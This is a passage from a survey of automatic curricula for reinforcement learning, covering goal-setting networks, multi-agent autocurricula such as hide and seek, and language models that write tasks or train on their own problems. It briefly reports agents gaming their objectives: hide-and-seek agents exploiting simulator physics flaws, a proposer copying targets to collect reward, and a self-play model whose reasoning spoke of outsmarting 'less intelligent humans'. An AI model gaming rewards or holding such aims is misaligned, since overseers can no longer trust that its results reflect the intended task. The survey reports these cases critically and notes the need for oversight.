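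Unlike Alice's demonstrations, Goal GAN doesn't guarantee that a goal can be reached, so its generator can place one inside a wall. The generator also doesn't take the current world as input, so it can't adjust when the set of possible goals changes from one episode to the next.

### Valid, feasible and varied goals

In *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained one agent to set goals for another. In one task, set in a furnished 3D room, the second agent has to make the centre of its view match a given colour. If the colour is green and nothing in the room is green, the agent may have to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the place where they meet.

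Racanière and colleagues use one network, the setter, to produce goals for an agent, the solver. They distinguish three properties of these goals. A goal is *valid* if some policy could achieve it, and its *feasibility* is the probability that the current solver will achieve it. *Coverage* is the variety of the goals. A third network, the judge, learns to predict feasibility from the solver's results. The setter receives some random numbers and a requested feasibility, such as 0.7. It learns to produce goals that the judge rates at that level, to make goals like those the solver has already reached (even by accident), and to vary its output.

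Finding pairs of colours required all three training signals, while some combinations of fewer signals were enough for single colours. Goal GAN did as well as the setter on a simple navigation task but worse on the colour tasks, where it tended to choose goals that were too easy. Racanière and colleagues ran each condition three times and used their own implementation of Goal GAN, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

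When the colours of the room changed every episode, a setter that could see the room trained better solvers than one that couldn't. The setter also needed to see its surroundings in a grid world where objects combine into new ones, but it couldn't reliably produce feasible goals when there were more objects and colours.

A curriculum that aims only for difficulty can also teach useless skills. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips. They similarly object that asymmetric self-play helps only if undoing or repeating Alice's actions resembles the tasks people care about. When they knew which tasks they wanted, they added a training signal that pushed the setter towards those tasks. The solver then learned to find pairs of bright colours much faster than with the ordinary setter, but it learned nothing when trained only on those pairs.

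### AMIGo: goals as a way to explore

In *Learning with AMIGo* (Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals), Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) used invented goals to help an agent find a rare reward. In Minigrid, a teacher network picks a square, and the student agent must change what is on it by moving there, picking up a key or opening a door. The student gets one reward for doing this and another for achieving the game's real objective.

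The teacher earns 0.7 if the student reaches the goal in at least t* steps, and loses 0.3 if the student is faster or fails to reach it. If q is the probability of a slow success, the teacher's expected reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q), or q − 0.3. This reward is highest for goals that the student reaches reliably but slowly, whereas learnability is highest for goals that the student reaches half the time. The threshold t* goes up by 1 after ten slow successes in a row, so the teacher has to set longer tasks to keep earning the reward.

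The table shows rewards from the real objective, averaged over five runs. In the corridor tasks, the student has to find the key to a locked room, and in the maze it has to open doors and a chest in the right order.

| Method | Corridor, medium | Corridor, hard | Corridor, hardest | Maze, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar states | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
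| Asymmetric self-play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo was the only method to score at all on the two hardest tasks, but its results varied widely. In the maze, the standard deviation was 0.34, as it would be if one of five runs scored 0.85 and the others scored zero. Campero and colleagues tested only the reverse game of asymmetric self-play, so the repeat game might have done better. AMIGo's teacher also has to see the whole grid, and it gets an extra reward for choosing squares whose contents change between episodes, which wouldn't suit every environment.

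### Following learning progress

A goal of intermediate difficulty may still teach nothing. If success depends on a coin flip, the agent succeeds half the time however long it practises. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) make this objection to Goal GAN in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* and propose tracking changes in the agent's score instead. The objection also applies to learnability.

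The teacher chooses courses for the two-legged walker, whose goal stays the same. It gives each new course a value by finding the most similar earlier course and taking the absolute difference between the walker's scores on the two. A rise from 60 to 150 gives a value of 90. A drop from 240 to 180 gives a value of 60, so the teacher also returns to courses that the walker is forgetting. It then groups the latest 250 courses into clusters and draws 80 percent of new courses from them, favoring clusters with high values. It picks the other 20 percent at random in case the walker has begun to make progress elsewhere.

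Portelas and colleagues tested this on courses with stumps up to 3 units high, with 32 runs per method. The walker mastered 39.6 percent of the test courses, compared with 18.2 percent after random training. Raising the maximum height to 5 made many more courses impossible, and the shares fell to 34.3 and 12.6 percent. A hand-written curriculum did better early on but ended on courses that the walker couldn't learn, and the walker forgot the easier ones. With shorter legs, the hand-written curriculum did best, because most courses were impossible and it had been designed with knowledge of where the easy ones were. A four-legged walker mastered nearly all the courses even with random training.

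Florensa and colleagues directly compared learning progress and intermediate difficulty as criteria on the ant and found very similar results. Estimating progress takes extra attempts, so it is probably worthwhile mainly where many tasks are impossible or depend on luck.

### Who decides what a goal is

In all these systems, people chose the form that a task could take and the test for success.

| System | Form of a task, set by people | What counts as success |
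|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | A state that Alice reaches, or the one it started from | Bob matches the chosen features in time, such as the worm's location |
| Plappert and colleagues | Positions and orientations of objects on a table | Every object is within 4 cm and 0.2 radians |
| Goal GAN | Coordinates within a fixed range | The agent comes within a set distance |
| Setter-solver | A colour, a pair of colours or an object | The agent sees or makes something close enough |
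| AMIGo | One square of the grid | The contents of the square change |
| Portelas and colleagues (2019) | Terrain settings and their ranges | The teacher sees only the walker's score, and researchers count 230 as mastery |

Alice has the most freedom in setting goals because it can find arrangements that nobody listed. In OpenAI's experiments, it built a tower and steadied it with a joint of the arm. It still can't set a goal that depends on something outside the features its designers chose, such as moving an object quietly.

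### Recent work

Researchers have continued to combine these ideas. *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026), which trains robots to shape flexible objects, takes its candidate goals from states the robot has already reached, so they are feasible for much the same reason as Alice's. A learned model predicts how close the current policy would get to each goal, and the program gives priority to those the policy would narrowly miss. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses self-imposed goals to train policies that adapt to new tasks. Systems such as *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), *GASP* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) apply the split between Alice and Bob to language models.

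Simple rules are still used to set goals. *Prepare to Turn* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to run through a series of goals without a second network to choose them. The program allows longer distances and sharper turns when the robot reaches more than 80 percent of its recent goals, and makes the goals easier when it reaches fewer than 20 percent.

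## Letting opponents supply the challenge: multi-agent autocurricula

In asymmetric self-play, Alice earns a reward for giving Bob difficult tasks. An opponent in an ordinary game needs no such reward, because a player makes the game harder for the other side by improving.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use the word *autocurriculum* for a sequence of challenges that learners create by adapting to one another. They illustrate the idea with Go. If a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a learner that has found this solution has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones block black's expansion, produces a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

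Here, a challenge is a change in how well one policy performs relative to others. A lone learner usually has to try unpromising actions to find better ones, but in a game with other learners, an agent that always does what has worked best so far still meets new situations because the others keep changing.

Some of these challenges come from rivals, and others arise inside a group when its members coordinate badly or have conflicting interests. In a shared fishery, for example, each member gains by catching more, but the fish run out if everyone does. In one simulation of this kind of problem, some agents learned to punish those who took too much. That created a new problem, because punishing others puts an agent at a disadvantage, so each agent does better if another does the punishing.

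### Hide and seek

The best-known experiment on autocurricula is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

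An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. On each later step, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite score. If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of the 144 scoring steps, each hider ends with 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker with −56. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

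All the agents use the same network, so each side always faces opponents at about its own level. Six strategies appeared in turn. The last episode count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a fort from boxes and walls, and lock it | About 25 million |
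| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box they aren't using before they build | 458 million |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too.

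The teams also had to coordinate. Hiders often each brought a box to the building site. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Unlike members of a fishery, team members have no reason to work against each other, because they share a reward.

Box riding was one of several behaviours that exploited flaws in the simulator. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Without a penalty for leaving the area, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running. OpenAI warns that agents quite often find such flaws, and the problem goes well beyond games with opponents. In an autocurriculum, though, one side's exploit becomes the other side's next problem,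 and the last two of the six stages exist only because of the flaw that allowed box riding.

### Fixed rules

The reward and the rules stayed the same for all 458 million episodes. Only the random layouts and the other agents' behaviour varied, and the agents could not add a new kind of object or change what counted as winning.

The designers' choices also determined how many stages of strategy appeared. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, only four appeared. When they also limited each team to one agent, only two appeared, and the hiders just ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

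Changing the reward produced a different sequence of strategies. In one variant, seekers scored by collecting food and hiders lost the same number of points. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Nobody had planned this, but it depended on a human-written rule that kept the seekers still during that phase. Baker and colleagues concede that the strategies in hide and seek are limited and that new ones probably won't appear after the sixth.

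### Did the skills transfer?

Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and let them continue learning. They compared these agents with new ones and with agents that had first trained on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
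| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left and right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the agents trained on the bonus |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as new agents, but slightly slower to reach it |

The result on the last task is surprising, because the agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues also tested agents saved at each stage. On the task of locking a box and returning, agents from the sixth stage did 20 percent better than agents from the first. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones. Playing the game seems to have improved navigation and memory without teaching building skills that carry over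 outside hide and seek. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores its skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse.

In the Quanta article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asks whether projects like this one aim to fit agents to a single niche or prepare them for situations they have never experienced. On these tests, the agents look more like specialists.

### Why rivalry can go in circles

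Players kept improving in hide and seek, but this doesn't happen in every game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain why in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). Some games are *transitive*, meaning that each player has a rating f and the expected result of v against w is f(v) − f(w). In these games, a player that improves against its latest opponent improves against everyone.

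No such ratings exist for rock-paper-scissors, because paper would need a higher rating than rock, rock a higher rating than scissors, and scissors a higher rating than paper. The table gives each move's score.

| Move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose self-play starts with an agent that always plays rock and trains each new version to beat the previous one. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, so training looks successful, but the average score never rises above 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part like this one, so larger games can contain both progress and circling. A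 network can also start circling by forgetting how to beat an old strategy, which then becomes effective again.

### Keeping a pool of past opponents

The usual remedy is to train against a pool of earlier versions as well as the current one. If the pool contains rock and paper in equal shares, paper averages 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so paper is the best reply even though scissors beats paper, the newest opponent. Once the pool holds all three moves in equal shares, every move averages 0 and the learner gains nothing by switching. Training against the pool therefore stops the cycling, although no move beats all the others.

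In *fictitious self-play*, the program draws opponents uniformly from all past versions of the agent, so the agent wastes many games on weak ones. *Prioritized fictitious self-play*, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II system AlphaStar, favours opponents that the agent struggles to beat. One variant gives each opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of winning and p sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. With p = 2, three opponents that the agent has a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 chance of beating get weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, or about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. XLand's pool of saved co-players served a similar purpose.

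The builder also has to decide which versions to save. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) adds a policy to the pool when its Elo rating, a measure of strength calculated from wins and losses, is 10 points above that of the current best. This keeps the pool small, but Elo ratings reduce strength to a single number. The rule could therefore reject a policy that reveals a cycle by beating the current best while losing to most other opponents.

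*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a pool of past opponents helps in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model rewrote programs, and an evolutionary search kept the ones that did best against the winners of earlier rounds. When programs faced the winners of the last ten rounds instead of only the last one, there were 77 percent fewer cycles, meaning sets of three winners in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

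Part of the reason may be that each new opponent matters less as the pool grows, so the task changes less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues also found that winners from 96 separate runs became better all-rounders and performed more alike against unseen human-written programs, although their code stayed just as varied. Opponents can thus push learners towards one general way of playing, whereas POET produced many specialists.

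### MAESTRO: choosing the level and the opponent together

An opponent pool does not determine which level to play on. A defensive opponent may be hardest to beat among winding corridors but easy to beat in an open room. In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with the learner's regret against three opponents on four levels.

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
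|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Level 3 and opponent C have the highest averages, so a program that chose each separately would pick a pair with a regret of 0.4. The highest regret in the table is 0.6, for opponent A on level 1.

MAESTRO looks for such pairs by combining an opponent pool with robust replay. It saves copies of the learner during training and uses each copy as an opponent with its own store of high-regret levels. For each episode, it usually picks the opponent whose store contains the level with the highest regret, but every opponent has a small chance of being picked. It then replays a level from the chosen opponent's store or tries a new random one.

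The separate stores matter because a regret score holds only for the opponent that produced it, and goes out of date if that opponent keeps learning. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this problem in a simulator where many cars train by self-play. When an update improves some cars, they take new paths and get in the way of others, so there is still something to learn from the traffic scenes. But each update draws on more than half a million interactions and changes the policy so much that the stored scores quickly become unreliable. The paper spreads training over more scenes to make it less dependent on any one score.

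Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on laser tag in a grid of walls and on a two-car racing game. They compared it with six baselines, each combining random or replayed levels with one of three kinds of self-play. The tests used human-designed levels and opponents the agents hadn't met. MAESTRO did best in both games, with ten training runs per method in laser tag and five in racing. Plain self-play was ahead early in laser tag because it updates the learner more often. MAESTRO's agents also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates.

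Early in training, the laser-tag grids grew larger as the program tested the learner's ability to find its way. As the opponents improved, the program unexpectedly shifted to smaller grids with many walls, where the players meet sooner and more often. The program could change the layout and the opponent but not the rules, and a hit was always worth 1 point.

### Teams and real drones

MAESTRO is built for two players with opposed interests, so it doesn't cover cooperating teams. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives recordings of teams in StarCraft battles to a model that can interpret video, which chooses the next battle from a fixed list. In one recording, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers but lost to the last enemy. Its win rate was 0 percent, so a learnability score would have dropped the task. The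 model kept it, and the win rate rose to about 80 percent. The method produced better curricula than numerical scores or the same model without video. The model selects the challenges, though, so they don't arise from the agents' own interaction.

Competition has also produced useful skills on physical machines. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two simulated drones against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind its rival, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and sharp turns. The usual method rewards a drone for getting closer to the next gate. On tracks with obstacles, drones trained that way completed none of their test runs, because going around an obstacle requires first moving away from the gate.

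The drones trained by racing won an average of 91 percent of their simulated races against drones trained in three other ways. One of the three used the same reward without a rival, so training against an opponent made a difference. The racing drones learned to block their rival and flew more slowly once it had crashed. They also lost less speed in the move from simulator to real hardware than drones trained on the usual reward did.

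The drones had trouble with unfamiliar opponents. On the real track, the racing drone crashed in all three races against a badly flying rival trained with another method, twice while clearly ahead. Three races are too few to estimate a crash rate, but the crashes are consistent with how the drones had trained, against a single partner that was learning alongside them. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that more random variation in training and adaptation during the race might help.

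## Having language models write tasks and environments

In hide and seek, people wrote the code that set the objects and the rules. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can write such code. Some researchers have a model write simulated worlds in which a separate agent trains. Others have it write problems and then train on them itself. Both approaches need seed material to start from, a format for the tasks, and a *verifier*, a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

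### Which tasks are worth learning

Code can describe so many tasks that difficulty alone is a poor guide to which ones are worth training on. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different positions. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a curriculum based on learning progress could get stuck there. Formulas for novelty don't solve this, since a program can score well on them with trivial variations.

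Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge. People write a lot about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their text may have learned some of their judgement. The researchers call it a *model of interestingness* and tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They started with 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones.

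The program weights each task by the agent's recent learning progress. It then tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and multiplies the weight of every task that the model labels boring by 0.001. If making a pickaxe and collecting seven pieces of wood start with equal weights, and the model labels only the wood task boring, the agent practises making a pickaxe a thousand times as often. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks weighted by learning progress alone. The test suited the method, though, because the boring tasks repeated the interesting ones with a different number, which a language model can easily detect.

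### OMNI-EPIC: environments as programs

OMNI chose among Crafter tasks that people had listed. *OMNI-EPIC* keeps OMNI's judge and also has a language model write each task as a Python program for PyBullet, a physics simulator. The system starts from three short task descriptions in English and then repeats five steps.

1. **Propose.** The program picks a random task from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including some that agents failed to learn. It asks the language model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
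2. **Code.** The model turns the description into functions that set up the world, advance it by one time step, compute the reward and end the episode. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. **Check.** The model compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the program discards it if the model finds it uninteresting.
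4. **Train.** An agent practises the task with reinforcement learning, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already solved.
5. **Archive.** If the agent succeeds, the task enters the archive. If not, the model revises the program, for instance by simplifying the world, and the agent tries again. After a set number of revisions, the task enters the archive as a failure.

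The language model also writes the verifier, separately from the reward function. For the task "run forward", the reward might increase with speed at every step, while the verifier only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. The agent never trains on the verifier's output, so it has less opportunity to learn to exploit the verifier. But the verifier can still be wrong. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, their judgements matched the verifier's 72.7 percent of the time. These errors can affect the curriculum, because the proposals depend on which tasks the archive lists as solved.

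The agents in the experiments were simulated R2D2 robots with six actions, such as turning and jumping. In one run, the agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model rejected one task as uninteresting. Early on, they learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it by starting from the policy trained on the second bridge. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

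In five runs, the full system produced more tasks that were new, solved and interesting than versions without the archive or without the request for interesting tasks. This comparison favours the full system, because a language model judged which tasks were interesting and the full system had already used such a judge to select its tasks. In longer runs, the full system also produced more varied tasks, but the researchers skipped training in those runs and assumed that agents could solve everything. Each agent is a specialist, as in POET, and the researchers didn't test whether any of them could handle other tasks.

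### Dreaming in Code: levels for one difficult game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* introduces DiCode, which writes levels meant to help an agent get better at one fixed game, Craftax, whereas OMNI-EPIC has no target task. In Craftax, the player gathers resources, makes tools, fights, and descends through the floors of a dungeon. Many skills depend on earlier ones, so an agent that can't make armour rarely survives long enough to practise fighting on the lower floors.

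A DiCode level is a program that changes the game. It can arrange the terrain, give the player equipment, weaken the monsters or change the conditions for reaching the next floor. It also sets a goal by combining achievements from the game's own list. People supply the first levels and the interface that programs use to change the game. The game's code registers which achievements the player has reached.

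To make a new level, the program looks for levels that the agent completes at least half the time and that have no offspring, or only offspring that the agent completes less than a quarter of the time. In the second case, earlier attempts to raise the difficulty went too far. The program chooses among these levels in proportion to learnability, p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. If two levels qualify, with success rates of 60 and 90 percent, they score 0.24 and 0.09, so the program picks the harder one 73 percent of the time. The language model reads the chosen level's description and the agent's results, describes a new level, and then writes its code. The program discards levels that crash in a short test run by the agent. In one case, the model had given the agent workstations and extra resources to help it make iron armour. Once the agent did this well, the model wrote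 a version without the help and with a longer goal.

The agent spends 20 percent of its training on the full game and the rest on new and replayed levels. Craftax gives small rewards for easy actions such as eating, and an agent could collect these rewards and ignore a level's goal. The language model would then be unable to distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent had ignored. DiCode therefore gives a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average score on the full game.

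The researchers trained each method for 2 billion steps and tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds. The table gives average scores for DiCode, for altered versions of it, and for ordinary training on the game.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DiCode, with a language model of 235 billion parameters | 48.55 |
| Starting level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model of 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
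| Language model of 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training on the full game | 41.59 |
| Language model sees neither an earlier level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Prioritized replay and Sampling for Learnability did no better than ordinary training, the strongest of the competing methods, probably because they could choose only among the game's random seeds, which change the terrain but not the rules or the starting equipment. Most of DiCode's gain disappeared when the language model could set only the goal, and all of it did when the model was given no information about the agent. Writing levels as code was therefore useful only when the model could make a level easier in ways that suited the agent's current abilities.

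DiCode's advantage was largest in skills that depend on many others. Its agents made iron armour in 47 percent of episodes, compared with 15 percent for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15 percent of episodes, which agents trained by the other methods never did. The comparison counts game steps but not the language model's computation. DiCode also can't invent mechanics that the game engine doesn't support.

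### Absolute Zero: a model that trains on its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the separate agent. A single language model acts as both the *proposer*, which writes problems, and the *solver*, which attempts them, and it learns from both roles. Every problem comes from a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. For example, a program that doubles each number in a list and adds up the results returns 12 for the input [1, 2, 3]. Each of the three types of problem hides a different part, either the program, the input, or the output.

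| Type | What the solver sees | What it must find | Test of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3] | The output, 12 | It equals the real output |
| Abduction | The program and 12 | An input that produces 12 | The program returns 12 for it |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | It also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs |

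In the abduction problem, [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], because the test runs the program instead of comparing inputs.

The proposer writes a program and an input for each deduction problem, and Python computes the output that serves as the answer key. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages, or return different results when run twice, because self-play can collapse when unverified tasks enter training. The only human-written seed is a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it. The proposer sees a few of its earlier problems each time and has to write something different. People chose the three types of problem and the safety rules, and the model had already learned to program from text and code that people wrote.

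The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the fraction of attempts at its problem that succeed. It is 1 − s if some attempts succeed and some fail, and 0 otherwise. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer's reward is highest, at 7/8, when exactly one succeeds.

| Successful attempts | Proposer's reward | Learnability, s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
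| 1 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

With 2 successes, the proposer earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. With none, it earns nothing, because the problem may be impossible. A problem that the solver gets right once earns the most, but aiming for such problems is risky because the solver may fail every attempt. If the solver's chance of success is p, the average reward with eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term subtracts the cases in which every attempt fails. The average peaks at about 0.65 when p is roughly a quarter, so the reward favours problems that the solver gets right about two times in eight. Learnability favours easier problems, which the solver gets right half the time. The number of attempts also influences how hard the problems become. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to a success chance of about 6 percent.

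Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on three coding benchmarks, and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on its own programs. Its overall average of 50.4 percent was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. Some models trained on mathematics problems scored higher on the mathematics benchmarks, up to 45.8 percent.

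The proposer's reward contributed little to these gains. In a test with a related model, the overall average rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method and to 45.4 with training only in the solver's role. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from practising on verified problems, without any reward for choosing good ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) makes the same comparison and reports similar results. Training the proposer with the difficulty reward raised coding accuracy from 55.0 to 56.9 percent but left mathematics at about 48 percent.

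A version based on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, once writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The rewards depend on correct answers, valid problems and formatting, so nothing in the training discourages such text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight.

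### Rewarding relevance as well as difficulty

Two equally difficult problems can teach very different things. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* addresses this by giving the proposer 3,323 mathematical statements as targets, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Another program had translated them from existing mathematics problems. For each target the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes an easier, related statement, and the solver makes eight attempts at each of the two. The Lean compiler verifies the proofs.

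A third copy of the model, the *Guide*, scores each new statement for clarity and relevance to the target. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is 0.75, so a Guide score of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.6 and a score of 0.2 gives 0.15. The reward is zero for the easiest 30 percent of statements in each round. Some of the Guide's standards came from the researchers, who read the statements from a long trial run, identified flaws, and told the Guide to mark them down.

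After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove with four attempts at each. This doesn't show that the smaller model is better at mathematics, because it had trained on those same statements and its count includes every target it proved at any point in 6.3 million attempts. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, and curves fitted to the results predict that self-play would eventually reach a solve rate 7 percent higher.

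Most of that gain came from showing the proposer the unsolved targets. When the researchers removed both the targets and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training. When they removed only the Guide, the predicted final solve rate fell from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, a small difference given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. The Guide also kept the statements readable. Without it, more than 80 percent of the statements eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10 percent of the targets.

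CompassPlay replaces the judge with a calculation. A *gradient* is a list of numbers that describes how to change a model's weights to reduce its error on a problem. CompassPlay computes one gradient for the proposed problem and another for a set of reference problems, and rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between them. If the model had only two weights and the reference gradient were (3, 4), a problem with gradient (4, 3) would earn 24/25 = 0.96, because training on it would also help with the reference problems. A problem with gradient (4, −3) would earn 0, even if the solver solved it just as often.

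The coding experiments use the problem types and Python verifier from Absolute Zero. The reference set is 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions, none of which are shown to the proposer. Compared with the difficulty reward, CompassPlay raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, with three runs each. The extra gradients increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both methods had about 69 GPU-hours, the advantage shrank to 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

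CompassPlay also tested the reward on the 3,323 Lean targets. The reference was the solver's own proof of a target it had already solved. The proposer saw that target and learned to copy it, and by round 75, 96 percent of the eligible statements were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a score for how much the wording differs reduced copying to below 0.5 percent. With this change, CompassPlay proved as many targets in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40 percent less computing time. By round 150, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 targets and the difficulty reward 2,010, a difference that could be chance because each method was run only once.

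A problem's structure can also make it difficult. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the proposer writes practical planning problems, each with a mathematical formula and code. Commercial optimization software such as Gurobi computes the correct answer to the formula, and the solver sees only the description in words. The proposer gets a higher reward when the problem's variables and constraints depend on one another. Jiang, Wu and colleagues found that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. However, the software can't confirm that the description matches the formula.

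### Explorer-Zero: long tasks with checkpoints

A problem about a short program is self-contained, but a task such as organizing a shared expense across several phone apps depends on what the apps already contain. A proposer that writes such a task in advance may therefore ask for something impossible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer first explores the environment, then announces a task and carries it out. It can mark subtasks as it goes, and the program saves the state of the environment after each one and at the end. As with Alice in asymmetric self-play, the task is known to be possible because the proposer has just done it.

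The saved states are the verifier. The program returns the environment to its starting state, gives the solver the description, and compares the solver's changes with the saved ones. The solver scores 1 if it reaches the final state. Otherwise, it scores the fraction of subtasks it completed, such as 0.67 for two out of three. The seed material is the environment's starting states, with no human-written training tasks. People wrote the rules for comparing states, one of which treats two apples as interchangeable. These rules can't detect a vague description, so a solver that does something reasonable may still fail.

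The partial rewards matter because the training method learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If the solver has a 5 percent chance of success and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 66 percent of the time. The solver would learn nothing from those failures if it were rewarded only for finishing, but with rewards for subtasks it can still learn from the attempts that got further than others.

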